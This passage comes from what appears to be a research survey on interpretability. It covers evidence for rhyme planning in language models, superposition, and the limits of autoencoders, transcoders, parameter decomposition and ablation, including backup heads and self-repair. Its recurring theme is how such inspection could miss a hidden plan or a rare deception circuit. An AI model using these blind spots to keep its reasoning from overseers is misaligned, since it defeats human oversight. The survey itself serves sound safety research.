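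Testing every feature would be too slow, because 26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens give roughly 42 million combinations (the paper gives 4.2 million, apparently an error). The researchers therefore first looked for a small set of features that could recover at least 60% of the model's original prediction with all others set to zero. This left 20,000 to 30,000 combinations. They filtered these by the first criterion, then steered the remaining ones in clusters to test the second.

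Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria at any step of the line. One group of features responded to sounds such as "et" and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features for "habit" mattered only at the final token. The researchers' working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised, combining sound and theme cues at the last moment.

The pipeline can detect planning in this model. On 60 programming problems that Gemma solved, it classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one of the 13, Gemma had to sort pairs by their second element. A feature for the "1" that selects that element was already active several tokens earlier, before Gemma wrote a comma. Suppressing the feature made Gemma close the bracket instead of writing the comma.

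This is a useful positive control, but it does not show that the pipeline can detect a planned rhyme. The criteria require a feature for the particular word. If Gemma had planned only the sound "-abit" and selected the word later, the feature for that sound would probably not have met the criteria. The pipeline also covered only the outputs of MLPs, so it could have missed a rhyme that attention heads carry.

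### Steering 23 models towards another rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use a broader definition. Forward planning means representing some property of a goal word at a position before that word. The property can be just a rhyme sound. Backward planning means using that representation to generate the words in between.

The researchers tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma-2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama 3 families. They used 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ake". For each pair of rhyme families, they calculated a steering vector from the difference in average activations, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Steering at the last word worked in every model, and in most it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally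 rhymes. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

Successful steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning. A model that improvises could retrieve the sound it has to match from the first line only when it reaches the end of the second. Changing its record of that sound would then change the rhyme even without a plan. Maar and colleagues found that last-word steering typically works in the lower layers, where a model would be expected to store the word it has just processed.

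Their case for planning therefore depends on the words before the rhyme. In one example, Gemma-2-9B follows a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the earlier words lead up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If they do, the model should choose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. All the models did so, and the effect was about as strong for the new rhyme in steered lines as for the original rhyme in normal lines. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal in models from 1 billion parameters up, though weaker in small models.

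Shared subject matter might also explain some of this, because words that rhyme can be related in meaning, as "night", "light" and "bright" are. A first line about the night might lead to a second line about darkness, and a model could then fill in "light" because it fits the subject. Averaging over many words removes some of this shared meaning from the steering vector, but perhaps not all of it.

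Steering towards a specific word was much less effective. On a prompt that could end in "light" or "night", it changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. These models may select a rhyme sound early without selecting a word. If so, the criteria used for Gemma-2-2B would miss much of what they do.

### Choosing a rhyme without writing towards it

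Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for their two conditions, forward and backward planning, on rhymed couplets. They used 985 first lines on 43 topics. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time.

The researchers found that the larger models usually begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and cause the model to attend to the end of the first line. This brings features for the rhyme sound into the second line, where they eventually produce a rhyming word.

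To test for forward planning, the researchers multiplied the original rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added another couplet's rhyme features at seven times their usual strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This meets their first condition, since the features help cause the later rhyme.

For the second condition, the researchers compared the line written under steering with the original line. They removed the last word of each and steered the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the missing word. If the steered line led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered line than after the original. It did so about equally often after both. The results for the larger models slightly favoured backward planning, but they consider the evidence mostly negative.

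They did find some planning over shorter stretches. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they added such features to ordinary stories, larger models sometimes produced the whole phrase rather than just the word.

### The line break in 14 models

*Where's the Plan?* tests whether the coming rhyme is represented at the line break and whether the model uses that representation. It counts a representation as planning-compatible only if probes can predict the rhyme much better from the line break than from other positions. It counts the line break as a causally active planning site only if patching in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme makes the model end the new line with that rhyme.

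The probes detected the coming rhyme at the line break in many models. In the Gemma-3 family, they did better at the line break than at the first token of the second line, by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest. In the Qwen-3 and Llama 3 families, the gap was clearly above zero in the largest models but not in those with up to 8 billion parameters. The models may be copying the rhyme to the line break by attending to the previous word, without any later computation using that copy.

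For the patching tests, the researchers used five pairs of first lines and generated 20 completions for each. These are the results of replacing the activations at every layer for one token:

| Model | Other rhyme after patching the last word | Other rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

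In the 13 models other than Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break produced the other rhyme in 0 to 7% of lines. When the researchers patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, influence shifted from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Five pairs is a small sample, but steering vectors calculated from 1,000 prompts gave the same result in the largest model of each family.

The difference probably does not come from how the models split text into tokens. Qwen-3 and Llama 3 treat a comma followed by a line break as one token, while Gemma treats them as two. But the first lines that Maar and colleagues print have no final comma, and they too found the strong line-break effect only in Gemma models.

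### Where the verdicts clash

The studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because they often define planning differently, intervene at different positions, use different methods, or test different models and prompts.

| Models | Verdict for planning | Verdict against | Main source of the clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Plans in 13 of 60 programming problems (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*) | Improvises the carrot couplet (the same study) | Sample |
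| Gemma-2 family | The 9B model plans its rhymes (Maar and colleagues) | The 2B model does not plan "habit" (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*) | Sample, then definition |
| Qwen-3 8B and 14B | Lines lead up to their rhymes (Maar and colleagues) | Lines seldom do (Hanna and Ameisen) | Method |
| Qwen-3 32B | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme (Maar and colleagues) | The line break has almost no effect (*Where's the Plan?*) | Position |
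| All open models | Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B use the line break (Maar and colleagues) | Only Gemma-3-27B does (*Where's the Plan?*) | Sample |

Maar and colleagues discuss only one Gemma-2 model by size, the 9-billion-parameter one, so their results do not directly contradict the negative finding for the 2-billion-parameter model. Their claim that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters would include that model, but they count planning a sound as planning, while the criteria behind the negative finding require the model to plan a word.

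In Qwen-3 32B, steering and patching both work at the last word and both fail at the line break. Maar and colleagues treat the effect at the last word as part of a plan, while *Where's the Plan?* describes it as the model relying on the rhyme word throughout. The two papers don't conflict once these positions are separated, because they describe much the same measurement in different ways.

The two tests of backward planning could give opposite answers for the smaller Qwen-3 models because of how they were set up. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model had to guess the rhyme from the second line alone, and a weak hint there would be enough to beat chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, so the model could find the rhyme whether or not the second line led up to it, and a weak hint would make little difference. The second lines may hint at their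 rhymes, but too weakly to help the model much.

Only *Where's the Plan?* reports that just one model uses the line break, and it did not test Gemma-2-9B. Maar and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" and to the line break after them, but not to the line break at the end of the couplet. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not respond to the line break in this way, which fits the failure of steering there. Size alone can't explain which models use the line break, since a 9-billion-parameter model does and a 70-billion-parameter model does not.

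A sixth disagreement arose within one researcher's work. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported replicating Anthropic's planning site in Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A later note corrects this, as the effective position was the last token before the rhyme word, where only the rhyme was left to plan. The paper also reports that six methods that did not steer with rhyme-word features all failed to redirect the rhyme in Gemma-2-2B. These included steering vectors, which were tested in 2,520 trials, also at the final position. Maar and colleagues made similar vectors work in other small models by adding them at the last word of the previous line, so the failures are poor evidence that such vectors cannot capture a rhyme.

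Jacopin's follow-up tested the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When the model wrote a whole line, adding a rhyme word's feature at the line break made that word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. These may have been the wrong features, since Jacopin selected them for the words they directly promote. A further test avoided this problem by replacing all the activations at the line break, at every layer, with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline, and the test could detect an effect as small as 1.4%. This is a much better null result because it specifies the position tested and the smallest detectable effect, and does not depend on choosing the right feature. It agrees with the near-zero results for small models in *Where's the Plan?*.

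### Five heads that had to move together

Results from Gemma-3-27B show how easily a search for a mechanism can stop too soon. Replacing all the activations at the line break in the single most effective layer produced the other rhyme in 63% of lines (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%). *Where's the Plan?* then searched for the attention heads responsible by replacing the output of one head at a time in layers 27 to 45, and no head had a measurable effect.

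They next ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word, and replaced the outputs of several at once:

| Replaced at the line break | Lines with the other rhyme |
|---|---|
| Any single head | No measurable effect |
| Top three heads | Almost none |
| Top five heads | 46% |
| All activations, best layer | 63% |

Replacing five heads had almost three quarters of the effect of replacing everything. A stricter test changed only the information these heads received from the last word, and produced the other rhyme in 57% of lines. Replacing randomly chosen heads had no effect, however many were replaced, and neither did replacing MLP outputs. If Gemma-2-2B carried a rhyme in the same way, a search of MLP outputs at the line break could have missed it.

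A researcher who tested only the top three attention heads would have reported that attention heads do not carry the rhyme to the line break. Those three heads give 95 to 99% of their attention to the last word, while the next group gives only 35 to 55%. The researcher would probably have assumed that the three heads made up the whole mechanism, if there was one, and that a null result for all three was a thorough test.

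There are too many combinations of heads to test them all. Gemma-3-27B has 32 heads per layer, so these 19 layers contain 608 heads and about 680 billion possible sets of five. Replacing more heads does not solve the problem either, because in the stricter test the effect fell from 57% with five heads to 32% with fifteen.

The sudden jump may come partly from how the researchers measured success. They counted lines that ended in the other rhyme, so a head that made this rhyme more likely without making it win would have registered as having no effect. Suppose five heads each add one point to the original rhyme and other parts of the model add two. Replacing a head moves its point to the other rhyme:

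| Heads replaced | Original rhyme | Other rhyme | Lead of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

A count of winning rhymes changes only after the fourth head, but the winning rhyme's lead shrinks from the first. It is unknown whether Gemma-3-27B works like this, but a result from Maar and colleagues shows that the choice of measure can matter in this way. They replaced the outputs of two heads in Gemma-2-9B and measured the model's preference between the original and steered continuations. A negative score means the model prefers the original. On one couplet, the score rose from −4.94 to −1.07, compared with 0.93 under full steering. The two heads accounted for 66% of the effect, but the model still preferred its original continuation, so a test that recorded only the preferred continuation would have shown no change.

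The researchers kept looking in Gemma-3-27B because they already knew that replacing everything at the line break changed the rhyme. Without that 63%, the results for one, two and three heads would have looked like consistent evidence of absence. The null results for Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B don't have this weakness, because the researchers replaced all the activations at the line break, including the output of every head. That test could still miss a rhyme that the model stores in two places. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the line break, the model could still plan its rhyme from the last word, and it failed only when they blocked both.

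## Computation spread across many overlapping features

In Gemma-3-27B, researchers had to replace five attention heads together to change a rhyme. A network can spread a mechanism across far more components than that. Superposition lets it store more features than it has dimensions, and it can also compute on features stored this way. Each neuron may then take part in thousands of computations while contributing little to any one of them.

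### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress five numbers into two and then recover them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x holds the values of five features, some more important to the loss than others. W gives each feature a direction in a plane, b is a constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and left out the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

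Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest, which is nearly right. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with equal values, their sum points along feature 2, and the same procedure gives a positive value only for feature 2. These mistakes are rare if each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, because two or more are then active on only 8% of inputs.

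Large layers have far more room. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Suppose that 100 other features are active at strength 1. Each disturbs the reading of a given feature by about 0.016 in a random direction, and together they add noise of about

√100 × 0.016 ≈ 0.16

With a threshold of 0.5, a test for one particular feature would still be right more than 99.9% of the time. Listing all the active features is much harder. If the layer stores a million features, about 700 absent ones will exceed the threshold, along with the 100 that are present. Methods that look for a small set of features to explain the whole activation do better. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost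 as fast as k², while sparse optimization needs a width of only about k times a logarithmic factor.

### Computing with shared neurons

A planner also has to combine the facts it stores, such as "the eastern corridor is closed" and "the western corridor is open". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) shows that one layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. In this construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it responds only when at least two of them are active. The AND of a pair is the average output of all the neurons that read both features.

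For example, 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs. Give the layer 5,000 neurons, each reading a random 100 of the features, so that about 50 neurons read any given pair. If only features A and B are active, then:

- The 50 neurons for A and B all output 1, so their average is 1.
- For A and an inactive feature C, about 5 of the 50 neurons also read B, so the average is about 0.1.
- For two inactive features, the average is about 0.01.

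Each neuron contributes to 4,950 pairs. Ablating one neuron lowers the reading for A and B only from 1 to 0.98. A researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would therefore conclude that none of them mattered, even if the AND of A and B decided the network's first step. The readings get noisier as more features become active, so the method works only when few are active at once.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all these ANDs readable. A probe could therefore find "east closed and west open" in a network that never uses it.

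*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although they can store exponentially many. For 4,096 neurons, that is about 1.4 million features, ignoring an unknown constant factor. The proof counts how many bits the weights need to specify which functions the network computes. Shi and colleagues note that the limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family, and that a single function may need fewer neurons. The limit therefore can't rule out a plan in any particular network.

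It is less clear how often training produces this kind of sharing. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to 100 inputs. When trained with the usual squared error, the network handled half of the inputs and dropped the rest. When trained with a fourth-power loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it used 5 to 7 neurons for each input, and each neuron was used for 10 to 12 inputs.

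The evidence from language models is mixed. Marks and colleagues (2025) found that about 100 autoencoder features explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on a grammar task, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which suggests that some computations are less widely spread across neurons.

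### What autoencoders and transcoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition, but its approximation of the activations leaves an error e:

h = Dz + e

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this error is not just noise. A linear function of the activations predicted 70 to 95% of the variation in its size and, depending on the autoencoder, 15 to 72% of the error itself. Larger autoencoders mostly struggled with the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part that could not be predicted linearly stayed about the same size however many features the autoencoder had, as long as the number active at once did not change. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

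0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^−0.317

This gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million. The 18.6% floor is an extrapolation, and it may reflect how these autoencoders are trained rather than a limit on all methods.

An autoencoder can also explain much of the variance without finding the right features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two widely used types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. Another type recovered nearly all of them in the same setting. When some directions appeared much more often than others, the first two types recovered 7 to 9% of them, almost all frequent ones. An autoencoder could therefore easily miss a feature that the maze network uses only in difficult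 mazes.

The penalty for active features can distort even the features an autoencoder learns. Suppose the maze network represents "go west" by a direction w₁ and "then turn north" by w₂, and w₂ is active only when w₁ is. When both are active, h = w₁ + w₂. A dictionary containing w₁ and w₂ needs two active features to reconstruct h, while one containing w₁ and w₁ + w₂ needs only one, which lowers the penalty. With the second dictionary, the "go west" feature is inactive whenever the network also plans to turn north. A researcher who checked only that feature would then wrongly conclude that the network had not chosen west.

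This effect, called absorption, also occurs in real models. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for words that begin with S was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word encoded its first letter instead. Wide dictionaries may also split one feature into many, and narrow ones may merge features that often occur together. In GPT-2 small, information about which of two positions a name occupied was split among at least ten autoencoder features, most of them active on different prompts. Ablating any one would have affected only a small share of prompts.

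Transcoders have similar problems, and their errors add up when they replace several layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. Weighted by strength, 61% of the paths from input to output ran entirely through these features, and the other 39% passed through error terms. With a separate transcoder at each layer, 37% ran entirely through features. Leaving out 39% is a lot, although researchers disagree about how much of a model a safety argument has to explain. The resulting graphs reproduce the model's output exactly on the prompt studied only because the method adds the errors back. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so the graphs do not explain why a head attends to one position and not another.

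The replacement is much less accurate without the errors added back. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for its best cross-layer transcoder. In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Even a transcoder with no error could hide a search. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* argues that the sparsity penalty favours transcoders that skip intermediate steps. Suppose one layer of the maze network computes that the eastern corridor is closed, and a later layer uses this result to select west. A single cross-layer feature could respond to the arrangement of walls and write both results, which incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two features. The researcher would then see one learned rule linking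 the walls to "west", and could mistake a comparison of routes for amortized planning.

### A plan in the unexplained part

These figures don't rule out a plan in the error. In a layer with 100 equally strong active features, each accounts for about 1% of the squared length of the activations. If a million-feature autoencoder leaves 22% of that squared length unexplained, the error could contain about 22 such features, and one would be enough to represent the chosen corridor.

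A component's share of the variance is also a poor guide to its influence. Shi and colleagues describe a report by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who split a language model's representations of concepts into two components, one of which accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. Replacing this component with the same component from another concept put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the larger component was replaced. The report used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

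Researchers can measure influence more directly by replacing a model's activations with a reconstruction and measuring how much the loss increases. Like a probe's average accuracy, though, the average increase can hide a rare plan. If the replacement raises the loss by an average of 0.1 per token, and losing the plan adds 3 to the loss on one token in 1,000, the plan accounts for only 3% of the increase.

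Later parts of the network must be able to detect a hidden plan in order to use it, which limits how well it can be hidden. With noise of 0.16, a later neuron could not rely on a feature of strength 0.05. The network could avoid the noise by keeping the plan's direction at right angles to whatever else is active, but then a well-trained linear probe could avoid it too.

A researcher can also test the error as a whole, without interpreting it, by patching only the error from a maze where the correct first step is east into a run where it is west. If this changed the first step in 2% of such pairs, the error would be enough to switch the decision in about 2% of similar cases. That figure would be an estimate from sampled mazes, not a formal bound. Like the line-break tests on couplets, this test could miss a plan stored in two places, here the error and the features.

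### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. The parts add up to the original weights, so they can account for attention as well as MLPs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method and recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but each part took as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by using small pieces of single weight matrices, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied that method to a toy transformer and GPT-2 small.

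Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix, apart from those that convert tokens to and from activations, as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads one direction, v_c, and writes another, u_c, while Δ is the remainder. An auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training then requires the output to stay the same when the unimportant pieces are removed, fully or partly and in any combination. The method searches for the most damaging combinations during training, because removing all the unimportant pieces at once could hide the effects of two pieces that cancel each other out.

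The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 were important at an average token. Some pieces spanned several attention heads. In further runs, the number of pieces in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, whether the limit was halved or quadrupled. Transcoders, by contrast, used more features whenever more were available, which is a sign that features were splitting.

The decomposed model is noticeably worse when it runs only on the pieces marked as important. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model needed to reach the same loss:

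| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder at a single layer.

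For a claim that something is absent, the worst case matters more than the average. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of unimportant pieces to remove, the divergence between the model's output and the original was 0.83, where zero means identical. After 320 steps it was 40, a drastic change. A piece marked as unimportant can therefore still affect the output in combination with others. Bushnaq and colleagues do not consider complete robustness desirable, though, and there is good reason to agree, because an adversary that can adjust thousands of pieces is close to building a new network out of the old one's parts. Its success does not show that the original network used those pieces.

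Rare mechanisms are a more serious problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* counted a piece as in use if its average importance was above one in a million, so a mechanism needed on only one token in 10 million would not count. The post announcing the paper describes the approach as more or less ready for models people care about, but a commenter on the paper doubts that transformers are sparse enough for this kind of explanation. The commenter also suggests that circuits for deception might be active on about one token in 10,000 during pretraining but much more often in later training. If so, a decomposition based on pretraining text could give them too little weight.

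### Training networks with few connections

Another response is to train networks that are easier to untangle. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they isolated the smallest circuit that still worked by freezing every other component at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

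The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit still works when everything else is frozen, and removing it severely impairs performance. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which this task does not use. A researcher could check all 32 to learn what else these components do, but an ordinary network would have far too many to check.

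Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. One model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. The model failed in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

At a fixed size, removing more weights makes a model worse at predicting text, and the loss is large. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They say these models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero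 weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models, but showing that a model does not plan would also require accounting for the rest. The three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand handle quotation marks, brackets and variable types. None of these tasks requires look-ahead, so it is unknown whether a planning circuit would be as small.

To study existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. Their results are preliminary. Finding no planning in the sparse model would be evidence about the ordinary one only if the bridges captured everything relevant. Any plan the bridges failed to translate would again be in the reconstruction error.

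## Backup components and the limits of ablation

A researcher can ablate, or remove, part of a network without interpreting it and check whether the network's behavior changes. This test can miss planning if two parts can do the same job, because when one is removed, the other still does it. Removing any single part of the maze network could therefore leave its behavior unchanged even if the network plans.

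### Two equal signals

Suppose the maze network has two components, A and B, that each compare the routes and output 1 when west is better. A later layer uses the larger of the two outputs:

signal for west = max(A, B)

| Ablated | A | B | Signal for west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither ablation has any effect alone, but together they remove the whole signal. This is worse than with neurons in superposition, where each neuron has a small effect and the effects roughly add up to the total.

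Restoring components can reveal mechanisms that removing them does not. If A and B are both ablated, restoring either one returns the signal to 1. But restoring one component does nothing when a mechanism needs two parts at once, so *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines restoration with removal. The combination can still miss a two-part planner with a two-part backup, because removing any one part leaves the other pair working and restoring any one part leaves both pairs incomplete.

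### Counting the combinations

The only complete check is to ablate every combination. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads in total. The number of ways to choose k of them is

144! / (k! × (144 − k)!)

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating each head once on 48 prompts took 2.9 seconds on a single graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per ablation. At that rate, the full check would take:

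| Heads ablated together | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 2.7 hours |
| 5 | about 481 million | 112 days |
| 11 | about 9.3 quadrillion | 6 million years |

Testing sets of five heads is a reasonable requirement, since redirecting a rhyme in Gemma-3-27B took five. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and takes longer to run, so testing every set of five would take about 50,000 years. These figures cover one task and exclude MLPs.

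Sampling takes much less computation. *AtP* (2024) describes a method that uses a fast approximation to find the components with large effects, then patches random subsets of the rest to put a statistical bound on the effects it missed. A random half of GPT-2 small's heads contains any given set of five about 3% of the time, so at least one of 200 random halves would almost certainly contain the whole set. But ablating half of a network's heads damages it in many ways, so we could not tell from the resulting errors whether a planner was among the parts removed.

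### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-documented case of redundancy. It studied how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It measured the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. It traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the correct name to the output.

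To check for duplicates, the researchers ablated all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name to copy but keeps the grammar. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads were now writing the name. The researchers called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of the eight had closely resembled name movers. The other four had attended to both names equally or favoured the wrong one, so their normal behaviour gave little sign that they could take over.

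The MLPs are a second example. The model still did well when the researchers ablated any single MLP after the first layer, but it could not do the task at all when they ablated all of those MLPs together.

Redundancy also makes it possible for an incomplete explanation to reproduce a network's behaviour. If two identical circuits run in parallel and either one is enough, an explanation that includes only one will give all the right answers. Wang and colleagues therefore also required the explanation and the model to respond alike when they lose the same heads. For a set K of heads from the circuit, they measured

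incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference, C is the circuit and M is the whole model. They could not test every K. When they chose sets at random or removed whole classes of heads, the gaps were small and the circuit looked complete. Then they built sets one head at a time, choosing heads to widen the gap, and found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference.

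The same problem would arise if a bundle of heuristics reproduced every first step the maze network takes. A planner could still be running alongside them, and a few random ablations might well fail to reveal it.

Redundancy extends beyond copying names. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy in a language model, reports three attention heads that can substitute for one another. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), blocking a set of attention connections in any single layer had less effect than blocking them in four layers at once, because the model reads the same name in several layers.

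### Measuring self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They ablated whole layers of attention while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit caused by ablation.

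For most prompts and layers, ablation therefore gave a smaller estimate of a layer's importance than the layer's direct contribution to the answer did. McGrath and colleagues conclude that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, a small effect from ablation is especially weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same phenomenon for individual attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. They define

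self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where each Δ is the change caused by the ablation. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of many models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head. They find the incompleteness somewhat reassuring, because a few components matter far more than the rest and should still stand out after partial repair.

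That helps a researcher who wants to find the main components, but a claim that a mechanism is absent also has to cover mechanisms just above the claim's minimum size. Suppose the minimum is a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair restores 60% of it, as in the example. The researcher then has to look for a drop of 0.2, and on some tokens there may be no drop.

### Repair without a backup

Some self-repair is a side effect of normalization. Before the output step, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scale factor, S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so dividing by the new, smaller factor S′ amplifies everything that is left. If nothing else changes, Rushing and Nanda's formula gives

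Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is then 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This 2% change in scale is enough to explain the drop of 0.2 in their example, without any backup head. They estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. (Elsewhere in the paper, the 30% is a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

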